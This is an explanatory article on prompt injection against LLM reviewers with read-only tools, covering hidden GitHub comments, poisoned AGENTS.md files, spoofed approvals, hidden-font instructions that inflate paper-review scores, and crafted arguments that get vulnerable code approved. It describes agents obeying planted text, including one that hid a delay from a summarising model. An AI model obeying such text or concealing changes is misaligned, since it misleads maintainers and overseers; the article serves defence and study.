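# Prompt injection in the evidence an LLM reviewer reads with read-only tools

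## What does an LLM reviewer read, and why can that text influence it as an instruction?

An LLM reviewer is a language model that gives a verdict on, for example, a proposed code change, a job application, or a command that another program wants to run. Besides the text their operators give them, many reviewers have read-only tools, which are meant to fetch information without changing files, settings or remote systems. A reviewer can use these tools to open a file, search a codebase or list a directory before it answers. Whatever a tool returns to the model is called tool output.

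Tool output often contains text by people the reviewer's operator has never met, such as a contributor who wrote a file or a stranger who filed a bug report. These people may care how the review turns out. Prompt injection means writing text to make a model follow it as an instruction the author has no authority to give. Someone who targets a reviewer this way usually wants a verdict that the work under review does not deserve.

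### Kinds of reviewer

A pull request is a code change that someone submits for review before it becomes part of a project. Earlier LLM review tools mostly gave the model the diff, meaning the lines added and removed, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it had only the diff. By October 2025, OpenAI's system was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Limiting a reviewer to the diff would therefore make its reviews worse. But access to the repository also exposes it to text from everyone who ever added to the project, whereas a diff usually comes from one contributor.

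A security scanner searches an existing codebase for vulnerabilities without a particular change triggering the search. Its verdict is a list of findings, which may be empty. Other reviewers grade documents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. Researchers also use models as graders. In *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a set of prompt injection tests, GPT-5.3 judged from the record of each run whether an attack had worked.

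An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools to do so. The main agent, which does the user's task, usually runs inside a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval before it edits files outside its working directory or runs a command that needs the network. A person can answer these requests, or a second agent can, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes. This approval reviewer's main evidence is the conversation so far, and it occasionally runs a read-only check of its own.

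In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for using a second agent rather than adding a warning to the main agent's instructions. They say that training optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate model call has a narrower job, and developers can test and monitor it by itself. They do not claim that this guarantees security, and their testers found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

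### One review, step by step

Suppose a main agent asks to delete a directory called `old-data`, and the request goes to an approval reviewer.

The software around the reviewer first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. It includes the review policy, which states what counts as too risky, what the user may authorise and what form the answer must take. The software then adds the question, with the exact command and usually some of the conversation that led to it. It splits all this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before the model processes it.

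The model first outputs a tool call, a request to list the contents of `old-data`. The software runs the listing, appends the result to the context after the policy and the question, and runs the model again on the whole context. The listing shows some data files and a README, which usually describes what a directory holds. The model could answer now, but it makes another tool call to open the README. The software appends that text too, a short note stating that the data team has approved deletion of this directory and that no further check is needed.

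When the model finishes gathering evidence, it returns a verdict with its reasons. The code change that introduced OpenAI's approval reviewer, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, required the answer in a strict machine-readable format. It also made the system fail closed, meaning that it refuses the action if the review fails with an error, times out or returns malformed output.

Zhao and colleagues write this loop down formally for agents in general, and their notation fits a reviewer well. At step $t$ the context has four parts:

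$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\; C_{\text{user}},\; C_{\text{agent},t},\; C_{\text{env},t})$$

For a reviewer, the first part is the policy, the second is the question from whoever ordered the review, and the third is the model's own earlier messages and tool calls. The fourth is everything that came from outside, including the directory listing and the README. The extract of the main agent's conversation arrives with the question, but much of it is outside material too. A function $\Gamma$ turns the context into the model's input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model $\Pi$ produces the next output, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$. If $u_t$ is a tool call and the system allows it, the tool returns an observation $o_t$, and the software appends both $u_t$ and $o_t$ to the context to form $C_{t+1}$.

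Zhao and colleagues write the four parts separately and mark the fourth as untrusted, but $\Gamma$ combines them into one sequence of tokens, which is all $\Pi$ has to go on. The README can also affect how much evidence the reviewer gathers before its verdict, because the loop includes the README's text in the input when the model chooses between another lookup and an answer.

### Why a label does not bind the model

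Developers use role tags to mark where the text in a chat model's input came from. The tags distinguish the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own output and tool results. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a tool tag is supposed to signal outside content that the model should take into account but never obey. Developers also add their own delimiters inside messages. A commit note in OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* shows an approval request from April 2026 in which one pair of start and end lines enclosed the conversation and a second pair enclosed the action the reviewer had to assess. Each entry in the conversation was numbered and labelled as coming from the user, a tool call or a tool result.

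A person can see from that layout who wrote what, but the model receives the start line, the word "user" and the contents of a README as tokens in the same sequence. Developers train models to give some roles more weight than others, which makes a model less likely, often much less likely, to follow instructions in the roles given less weight. This training does not create a separate channel where text can inform the model's answer without any possibility of steering it.

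Databases do have something like that channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name, and a poorly written program pastes them into its query. A parameterised query prevents this by putting a placeholder where the name should go and supplying the name separately as a value. The database has already fixed which part is the command, so it treats the value as a string to store or compare, never as a command, whatever characters it contains.

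In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking the data sections of a prompt can make injection harder, but the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection. An LLM reviewer is also difficult to protect because it has to understand what it reads, whereas a database can compare two names without understanding either. The reviewer opens a README so that its meaning can affect the verdict, and a barrier that stopped the meaning from having any effect would make the lookup pointless.

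Ye and colleagues tried to measure how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the activations. Because only the tags varied, the probe could learn only from their effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the probe gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. The tags hardly affected the result, which depended on the style of the text.

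The same pattern appeared for text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output, which is the case a reviewer faces. In one model, the probe still rated such text as about 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most.

This is good evidence that a label can fail, but it doesn't show that labels and training achieve nothing. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands in a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time against most of the models, but 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. The researchers suspect that models resist these commands because they recognise familiar attacks, not because they register where the text came from. This interpretation is plausible but less certain than the measurements. Probing also requires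 access to a model's internals, which excludes the closed models behind many commercial reviewers.

### Direct and indirect injection

Lecture slides from UT Austin draw the standard distinction between direct prompt injection, where the attacker controls the prompt itself, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker controls a file, an issue, a web page, an email or a tool output that the model reads later while it works.

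The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly meant direct injection, in which a user types input designed to get around a chatbot's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Companies were then connecting chatbots to search engines and email, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the attacker no longer had to be the user. Anyone who could place text where the system was likely to retrieve it could remotely affect other people's sessions. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They also found that a model that had taken in an injected prompt would sometimes run further searches for evidence to support it, which bears directly on the review loop.

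Reviewers mostly face indirect prompt injection. The person who wants a certain verdict can seldom type into the reviewer's prompt, but often wrote the thing under review or something stored near it. In David C's recruitment example, a candidate hides a request for approval in the CV, and the grader reads it along with the work history. On GitHub, any account can open an issue on a public project, and the project's own agents may then read it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site does not display but an agent still receives. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items, and more than half targeted the maintainers' own triage, review or build agents. The count does not include attacks written in visible text.

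### Instructions and claims

The note in the README contains no order to approve anything, and this causes much of the difficulty in later sections. An instruction such as "Approve this" is neither true nor false, so the reviewer only has to ask whether its author has the authority to give it. Instructions in tool output don't carry that authority, so the reviewer can disregard them without losing any information about the case.

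"The owner approved this" is a claim that may be true or false. If it is true, it matters, because the owner's consent is much of what makes a deletion acceptable. A reviewer that ignored every claim in the files would have little reason to open them. The reviewer should treat such text as untrusted evidence, which can inform its judgement but has no authority to direct it.

False claims of approval are a known attack technique. Zhao and colleagues tested one type they call approval-chain spoofing, in which the attacker invents a trail of earlier reviews so that an unauthorised action appears to have consent already. Honest records can look much the same, so an agent could not tell the two apart by wording alone. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers, across 10 projects, that record approvals or bypassed checks. They class these as notes that projects leave for their own agents, and they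 warn that anyone who can post a comment could imitate one.

The first half of the note in `old-data`, that the data team approved the deletion, is a claim someone could check. The second half, that no further check is needed, is phrased as a claim but works as an instruction if the model acts on it, because it bears on the step where the reviewer chooses between looking further and answering. Even thorough training against commands in files might not make a model resist it, because it is not phrased as a command. The note may also be honest, since somebody on the data team could have written it last week to save a colleague some trouble. Neither the directory listing nor the file shows who wrote it, and the reviewer has not yet answered.

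## Where could instructions to the reviewer sit, and what could they ask for?

Besides opening the README in `old-data`, the reviewer could have searched for code that uses the directory, read the recent commits, or looked up the issue where somebody first suggested the deletion. Different people can write to each of these places, and almost anyone can write to some of them.

### Places, by who can write to them

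On a public GitHub project, anyone with an account can open an issue, and usually comment on one, without a maintainer approving the text first. Anyone who proposes a change also writes the pull request's title and description. The shortness of a title gives little protection. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier demonstrations in which researchers used only pull request titles and issue comments to extract credentials from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

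The same contributor names the branch and writes the commit messages. Git, which stores the project's history, also lets anyone making a commit enter any author name. Unless the commit is cryptographically signed, a maintainer's name on it does not prove that the maintainer wrote it. After a merge, commit messages stay in the project's history, where a reviewer working on something else may find them a year later.

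Files can contain outsiders' text, even though somebody has to accept a file before it enters the main branch. A reviewer of a pull request often reads the contributor's branch, where nobody has accepted the changes yet. Merged files can also include other people's libraries, copied in with their source comments and documentation, and test data may include real emails or saved web pages. A directory listing returns file names, so these reach the reviewer even if it opens no files.

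The text in a log or an error message is harder to trace to an author, because the program that produces it often copies in the data it was handling, such as the web address a visitor requested or the string that failed a test. Someone with no access to the project can put a sentence in its logs by sending a request to its website.

### Files that the harness loads as guidance

An agent instruction file holds a project's standing directions for AI agents, such as its coding conventions. AGENTS.md is a common name for one, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses CLAUDE.md. People who can edit a project's README can usually edit these files too. But the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools, may load an instruction file automatically and present it to the model as guidance from the project. The text then joins the policy in $C_{\text{sys-dev}}$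 or the question in $C_{\text{user}}$, instead of arriving with the tool output in $C_{\text{env},t}$. Training a model to distrust commands in tool output does little here, because the model is supposed to follow this file.

GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot code review, reads an AGENTS.md file at the root of the repository and applies the relevant instructions when it writes feedback, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review AGENTS.md support and UI improvements* (2026). A month later, GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced that Copilot would take instruction files from the head branch, which contains the proposed change, instead of the base branch, which receives the change after a merge. This lets a team try out instructions before merging them. It also lets a contributor change the guidance for the review of their own pull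 request by editing an instruction file in it. The edit appears in the diff, so a person who reads the change could catch it. GitHub's *Customize code review* warns that Copilot may not follow every instruction perfectly, and this applies to an attacker's instructions as well as the team's.

Approval reviewers can also depend on instruction files. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an automatic mode of Claude Code in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party description, the harness removes tool results from the classifier's input, so hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it directly. The classifier does receive the content of CLAUDE.md. This is reasonable, since a project's rules are relevant to what its agents may do, but it gives anyone who can change that file some influence over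 approvals.

Someone who isn't a contributor can also change the file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which NVIDIA's testers wrote a malicious library and added it to a small project. When Codex worked on the project, the library ran and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex followed the file and added a five-minute delay to the program. It also added a source comment with an instruction for any model summarising the pull request not to mention the delay, and the summary didn't mention it.

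NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk of a compromised library, which can already run code, and NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment. The test still matters for reviewers because the project's own coding agent wrote the comment. An approval reviewer that opens a file may be reading something the main agent recently wrote under the influence of somebody else's text.

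### What the page shows and what the tool returns

People usually read an issue as a web page, while a tool often returns the raw text from which the site builds that page. On GitHub, the raw text is Markdown, a plain-text format that uses punctuation to mark elements such as headings and links. It may include HTML comments, which are notes written between a start marker and an end marker. The site never displays these notes, but a tool that returns the raw text includes them. Projects often put them in issue forms to explain what belongs in each field without cluttering the finished page.

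Instructions can sit in text that a rendered page doesn't show. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in Google's gemini-cli project that looked like an ordinary report that the program crashed when an access key contained special characters. Nakibly and Babo found that the raw text also had an HTML comment, which a maintainer reading the page would not have seen. The comment was addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate issues and contained instructions for exposing a credential that the agent uses.

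Ways to hide text other than HTML comments, including invisible Unicode characters and lettering in the page's background colour, seem to be rare. Among the two million most popular repositories, Nakibly and Babo found 107 whose READMEs had hidden text for AI agents, and 105 of those used HTML comments. Text inside a code block stays visible, even in an HTML comment, because GitHub displays it exactly as written.

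Sometimes the reviewer receives less than a person would see. A reviewer that skips images cannot judge their contents, and Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a proof of concept that hid instructions for a coding agent in an image. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system for reviewing research papers that cut long texts to fit the model's context. Such a system is unaffected by instructions after the cut, but it also misses any evidence there.

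### What people hide on GitHub

The study by Nakibly and Babo is the first large count of this hidden text on GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created from 1 June to 30 September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 48 million items from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site, to extend the study back to August 2025 and include comments and reviews. In August 2026 the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the full collection, so the study covers comments much less completely than new issues.

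A trial search for typical attack phrases returned 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English and people discussing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text instead. They found it in about 4.9 million items, which two language models in turn narrowed to 13,141. More than half of these came from projects' own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. After those were removed, human reviewers read the remaining 5,251 items and kept 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, about 16 per million items.

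| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Typical purpose | Main authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | Claiming tasks, recording progress, passing on instructions | Project owners, members, collaborators and leads (94%) |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | Setting the language or format of a review, sometimes promotion | Contributors (181); owners, members and collaborators (132) |
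| Restricting other people's agents | 345 | Keeping agents out of sections meant for people, or making them identify themselves | Contributors (150); owners, members and collaborators (146) |
| Attacking other people's agents | 43 | Stealing credentials, using the agent for a side job, forging its verdict | Outsiders (30) |

Much of this text is harmless and some of it is useful. The OpenHands projects use a hidden note to keep AI agents out of one section of their pull request form, so that a person has to vouch for the testing. Forty-three findings are only requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. In ClickHouse, a database project, a maintainer told the project's AI reviewer to include a particular word in its report, which might look like tampering to someone who saw only the raw text.

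The 43 attacks are less than 2% of the findings, so a reviewer that took every hidden instruction as proof of an attack would nearly always be wrong. The language models that sorted the findings labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of these were among the 43 that remained after manual review. The models had classified the other 11 attacks as attempts to steer what an AI writes.

Outsiders posted 30 of the attacks. Another 11 came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories to get visiting agents to promote its work. The attackers seldom used new accounts; the median age of the accounts that still existed was 2.8 years. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove a flaw, so some attackers may have been seeking a bug bounty. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services could receive real secrets.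 Thirty-four of the 43 attacks were still online and intact on 10 November 2026, some in issues that maintainers had closed, so a reviewer that searches old issues can still retrieve them.

The rate of findings among new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June to 15.4 in September. Nearly all the growth came from projects coordinating their own agents, and attacks showed no clear trend. In issues, pull requests and comments, the study looked only for HTML comments, and it did not cover visible text, commit messages, source code or instruction files. It therefore gives a minimum for one kind of hidden text and no estimate for several of the places described above.

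### What an embedded instruction could ask for

Injected instructions would most obviously ask for a favourable verdict. Eight of the 43 attacks tried to forge an agent's output. In one, on Microsoft's agent-framework project, the hidden text claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue and gave the classifier the exact values that would let it through. The attacker could have learned those values from the project's public workflow files. Nakibly and Babo later replayed all 43 attacks offline, using five models in place of the targeted agents and imitation tools that executed nothing. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, the small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight attacks, including four of the eight forgeries but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

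Injected instructions could also ask for an undeserved refusal. A rival might want to block a good contribution, or an attacker might want to make the reviewer so obstructive that its operator switches it off. The attacker may not need to ask for a refusal. In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items. With the HTML comments removed, that fell to six, so the hidden text seems to have caused many of the failures, although none of the attacks was meant to cause one. A system that fails closed would treat a missing answer as a refusal. Refusing to process hostile text is safe in one sense, but it lets the text's author block a legitimate request.

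Other instructions would change what the reviewer reads. One could ask the reviewer to skip a directory or ignore a block of text. Honest projects give such instructions too. Nakibly and Babo found that one project, aidevops, tells its agents to skip anything between two particular markers because the text there is only a record of past work. If the agents don't check who wrote the markers, an outsider could hide something between the same pair. An instruction could also send the reviewer to files chosen to support the attacker's story or to use up the available time.

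An attacker may want only a misleading summary. The comment in the NVIDIA test contained no request for approval, and the added delay remained visible in the code, but a busy maintainer who trusted the summary would not have known to look for it. A reviewer can reach the right verdict and still mislead by leaving out the one problem that a person would have wanted to examine.

### How far hidden instructions moved review scores

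Peer review of research papers provides a cleaner test of how much hidden text changes a score, since the same model can grade a paper with and without the added text. The GitHub study cannot show this, because most of the attacks it found were meant to do something else. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They told the model to be critical and, for each possible score, gave it a reference paper on which the human reviewers had agreed.

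To add the instructions, the researchers altered a font so that its characters displayed as different ones. A person saw harmless text on the page, while the model received the underlying characters. One version told the model to disregard its other instructions and write a positive review with no negatives. It raised the model's mean score from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers a mean of 5.70, so the model already scored them 1.16 points higher without the injection, about three times the 0.35 points that the injection added. The strengths and weaknesses that the model listed barely changed with the injection.

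Specific instructions worked better than vague ones. When the hidden text asked for a perfect score of 10, GPT-5-mini gave one in 30% of cases, although it had never done so without that request. When the text asked for only one weakness, the model listed only one in 30% of reviews. The older GPT-4o-mini complied more often, nearly 57% of the time with the first request and up to 81% with the second. An average across vague instructions can therefore hide a serious vulnerability to instructions that name the field to change.

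*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison by many of the same researchers, tested 12 models on 898 papers, using the same font technique and one general instruction at the start of each paper. Of the papers that Gemini-3-Flash scored below 8 without the injection, between 63% and 69% reached 8 or more with it, depending on the conference. For GPT-5.4 the share was below 5% at all three conferences. For GPT-4o-mini it ranged from 94% at NeurIPS 2022 to 26% at ICLR 2025, so the result depends on the papers and the scoring scale as well as the model.

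These percentages are not directly comparable. Gemini-3-Flash gave generous scores, with only about 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8 before the injection, so its figure for that conference rests on roughly 40 papers. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of them below 8, and stricter scores generally have further to rise to reach the threshold. Strictness does not explain the whole difference. The injection raised the score by any amount for about three-quarters of Gemini-3-Flash's low-scoring papers, compared with 7% to 13% of GPT-5.4's. Some of the small rises may be noise, since Li and colleagues note that hosted models can vary slightly between runs even at settings meant to prevent it.

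In both studies, repeating an instruction achieved little, but the most effective position differed. Zhu and colleagues found slightly more high scores when the text was on the first page. In a separate test on Gemini-3-Flash, Li and colleagues got the strongest effect by placing it at the end of the paper, which raised 87% of low-scoring papers to 8 or more. The wording mattered more than the position. The follow-up tested no defences, and most of its models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families.

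In October 2026 Teo and colleagues also found that AI review systems remained vulnerable to manipulated submissions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cautions that a reviewer robust in one setting may fail with a different model, prompt or evaluation pipeline. This caution is quite relevant to reviewers with tools. Zhu and colleagues put the hidden text in the paper under review and gave that paper directly to the model, so the injection could change the score, but there were no later lookups for it to influence.

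### How an early instruction shapes later lookups

Each tool result stays in the context unless the harness removes it, so an attacker's text in the first result is part of the input for every later lookup and for the verdict. This makes the places a reviewer reads first, such as a pull request description, a directory listing or a project's top-level README, especially useful to an attacker.

Suppose the README in `old-data` had contained no claim of approval, only an instruction to consult `docs/retention.md` before deleting anything. The reviewer opens that file and finds a rule that allows the deletion of data older than a year. The listing shows files from three years ago, so the rule appears to cover them. But the same person wrote both documents, and the reviewer has not searched the code for programs that still read from `old-data`. The record of the review would show several consistent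 lookups, but nothing in it would indicate that this search was missing.

Even a small reduction in the search can matter. If each lookup has an independent chance $p$ of finding the program that still needs the data, a reviewer that makes $n$ lookups misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$, the reviewer misses it about 17% of the time after five lookups, but 49% of the time if it stops after two. Real lookups aren't independent, and a good reviewer would try the most informative search early, so an instruction that diverts it from that one search could do more damage than this calculation shows.

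There is less direct evidence for this effect than for changes in scores. In the GitHub replay, Nakibly and Babo recorded only one response from each model, so they could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. The closest observation comes from Greshake and colleagues, whose compromised model sometimes ran further searches to support the claims in the injected text. They tested a search assistant in 2023, and current reviewers may be better at looking for contrary evidence. But an honest README would also point to the retention rules, so a reviewer would have little reason to distrust the pointer in `old-data`.

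## Can false evidence mislead a reviewer that obeys no embedded instruction?

A reviewer could ignore every command it finds in `old-data` and still approve the deletion because it believes the README's statement that the data team approved it. If the data team gave no such approval, the reviewer has applied its policy correctly to a false premise.

### Obeying and believing

A reviewer obeys embedded text when the text changes what the reviewer is trying to do, for instance when an order in a file makes it give up a search. It believes embedded text when it keeps to its own task but accepts a statement in the text as a fact about the case. Training against embedded commands makes a model less likely to obey them, but doesn't teach it which statements are false.

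OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection only in terms of malicious instructions, but one of its examples is an email whose misinformation tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. OpenAI's advice on designing agents to resist such attacks also discusses filters that try to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones. These filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it.

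A false claim about a change can name a trusted author, report that the tests passed, describe a dangerous edit as a routine clean-up, or record an approval that nobody gave, all without mentioning the reviewer. Honest contributors make the same kinds of statements, so the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### How much a claim should count

Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle. Let $H$ mean that a change is harmful, $S$ that it is safe, and $E$ that a particular claim accompanies it. The rule states that $P(H \mid E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H)/P(E)$, and the same holds for $S$. Dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(E)$:

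$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the claim accompanies harmful changes with how often it accompanies safe ones. How convincing the claim sounds affects the result only through those two frequencies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the changes a project receives are harmful, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 19. A note that the security team reviewed the change accompanies 60% of safe changes and 10% of harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.60, or 1/6, which makes the posterior odds 1 to 114. Seeing the note therefore lowers the probability of harm from 5% to about 0.9%, and a reviewer is right to examine the change a little less closely.

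Now suppose that attackers learn they can add the note themselves, and 95% of harmful changes carry it. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, which raises the posterior odds to 1 to 12 and the probability of harm to about 7.7%. The note's wording hasn't changed, but a reviewer that still used the old ratio would underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of almost nine.

The note has even become slightly suspicious, because attackers add it more reliably than honest contributors do. Honest contributors might also start adding it to 95% of their changes, in which case the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 5%. A claim that anyone can write therefore deserves little or no trust. The note would be useful evidence again if only the security team could add it, because few harmful changes would then have it.

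A language model doesn't work out this ratio when it reads a note. Most such notes in its training text were presumably true, so it may well treat them as if attackers could not write them.

### How far claims move a verdict

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such claims in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* by keeping the code fixed and changing only the text around it. They tested eight models on short pieces of code, without tools. The C and C++ set had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 safe counterparts, and the Java and Python sets had another 2,212 vulnerable samples. The added text named a senior or junior author, reported that an earlier check had found the code safe or vulnerable, or described the task in a reassuring or alarming way, but it never told the model which verdict to give.

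Claims about who wrote the code and what an earlier check found changed many verdicts. Mistral Small 3 flagged 82% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the prompt did not mention an author, 64% when it attributed them to a principal security engineer, and 88% when it attributed them to a junior developer. Llama 3.3 flagged 28% after an earlier verdict of "safe" and 69% after "vulnerable". Claims about the author mostly had little effect on the commercial models, but the earlier verdict shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 28 percentage points. GPT-5.2 moved the other way, flagging 90% after "safe" and 81% after "vulnerable".

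Mistral Small 3 flagged 83%, 64% and 89% of the safe functions in the same three conditions, almost exactly its rates for the vulnerable ones. Across all models and conditions, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. The added text changed how willing the models were to flag code but hardly changed their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Mistral Small 3 had almost no such ability to begin with, so the fall in its detection rate from 82% to 64% overstates the protection that the claim removed.

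*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, to which the same caution applies. Six models reviewed 497 files, about half of them vulnerable and half already patched. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of each kind. When the prompt asserted that the file was free of the relevant type of vulnerability, it flagged 4% of the vulnerable files and 2% of the patched ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, falling from 96% to 89% on the vulnerable files, which was not a statistically significant change. The assertion was in the task prompt, which normally comes from the operator or user, so giving it some weight was not clearly a mistake.

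Shahriar and colleagues consider whether their models were using context sensibly. They argue that a warning might justify a closer look, but that a closer look at safe code should not produce more false alarms. This argument is incomplete because a reviewer that applied Bayes' rule to a warning it trusted would raise its estimate of the probability of harm for safe and unsafe code alike, and so flag more of both. The near-equal shifts show that the models gave weight to the claims, which is dangerous when an attacker can write them, but not that the models reasoned badly from them.

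The models' explanations are better evidence of a shortcut. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named the senior engineer as author. It identified the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and gave wrong explanations for the other five. Nine cases are few, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. Even under the neutral prompt, 46% to 71% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts, depending on the model, cited an unrelated problem.

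### Reviewers that can check a claim against the code

A reviewer with access to the repository should be harder to mislead, since it can compare a description with what the code does. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this with 33 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 20 real projects. In isolated copies of the projects, they submitted changes that undid the original security fixes. The reviewers were Claude Code, then running Claude 4.5 models, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. When the description only named the changed files, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. A bug in CodeRabbit's pipeline caused three of the four acceptances.

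Stock claims about the author's expertise or the change's correctness improved the attacker's result in only one of 264 tests, and the reviewer rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Some claims made the reviewer more suspicious. For example, Claude Code accepted one change with a plain description but rejected it when the description claimed a protection that the code removed. These reviewers coped well with attempts that were easy to recognise, as did the models that Ye and colleagues tested with plain injected commands.

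Claims written for the particular change were much more effective. A language model wrote arguments based on the code itself, and the reviewers approved 15 of the 33 changes at the first attempt. For the rest, the model revised its arguments after each rejection, up to ten times, and the total rose to 32. Four of these had already passed with the plain description, so the arguments reversed the verdict on 28 of the 29 changes that the reviewers had rejected with that description. The executable code stayed the same throughout.

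Many of these approvals were unstable. When the researchers repeated each successful review five times, Claude Code approved again in 76% of the repeats and CodeRabbit in 66%. But chance does not explain the result, because in repeat reviews of the rejected changes with their plain descriptions, Claude Code approved only 4% of the time and CodeRabbit 8%.

One description contained a formal proof that a change could not let users see records they had no right to see. The proof assumed that the software still enforced the rule that the change removed, and the reviewer rated the security of the change 10 out of 10. In another case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a function that makes user input safe to display. The program never called the function at that point, but the search correctly matched its name in a comment. CodeRabbit took the match as evidence that the protection was in place and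 dropped its objection.

This kind of attack can succeed much less often than 32 times out of 33. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, repeated it on 159 vulnerabilities from 132 repositories. It succeeded in 8.2% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5. These reviewers were newer and could run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had not allowed Claude Code to do. The attacker also had at most five reviews instead of eleven, and an approval counted as a success only if a working exploit confirmed that the vulnerability remained. Neither study shows how much each difference matters, but together they suggest that text alone is less effective against a current reviewer that tests the code.

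### What the reviewer's feedback gives an attacker

In Gong and colleagues' own attack, the attacker changed the code instead of the description. After a rejection, the attacker fixed the problem the reviewer had reported but kept the vulnerability exploitable another way. This succeeded in 33 of the 159 cases (20.8%) against Sonnet 5 and 25 (15.7%) against GPT-5.5.

In one case, a package served files from a chosen directory. The reviewer objected that a path check let requests reach neighbouring directories, and the attacker added the check the reviewer asked for. The reviewer tested the new version, confirmed that it blocked those requests, and approved it. But the package still followed links inside the directory to files outside it. The repair worked and the test results were accurate, but the reviewer treated them as evidence that the whole change was safe.

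A reviewer's feedback can help an attacker appear honest. Ordinarily, a careful repair of a reported problem may be some evidence of good faith, because honest contributors make such repairs more often than attackers do. Once the reviewer explains exactly which repair it wants, an attacker can supply it too. Such repairs then become more common among harmful changes, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favor of good faith and makes the repair weaker evidence.

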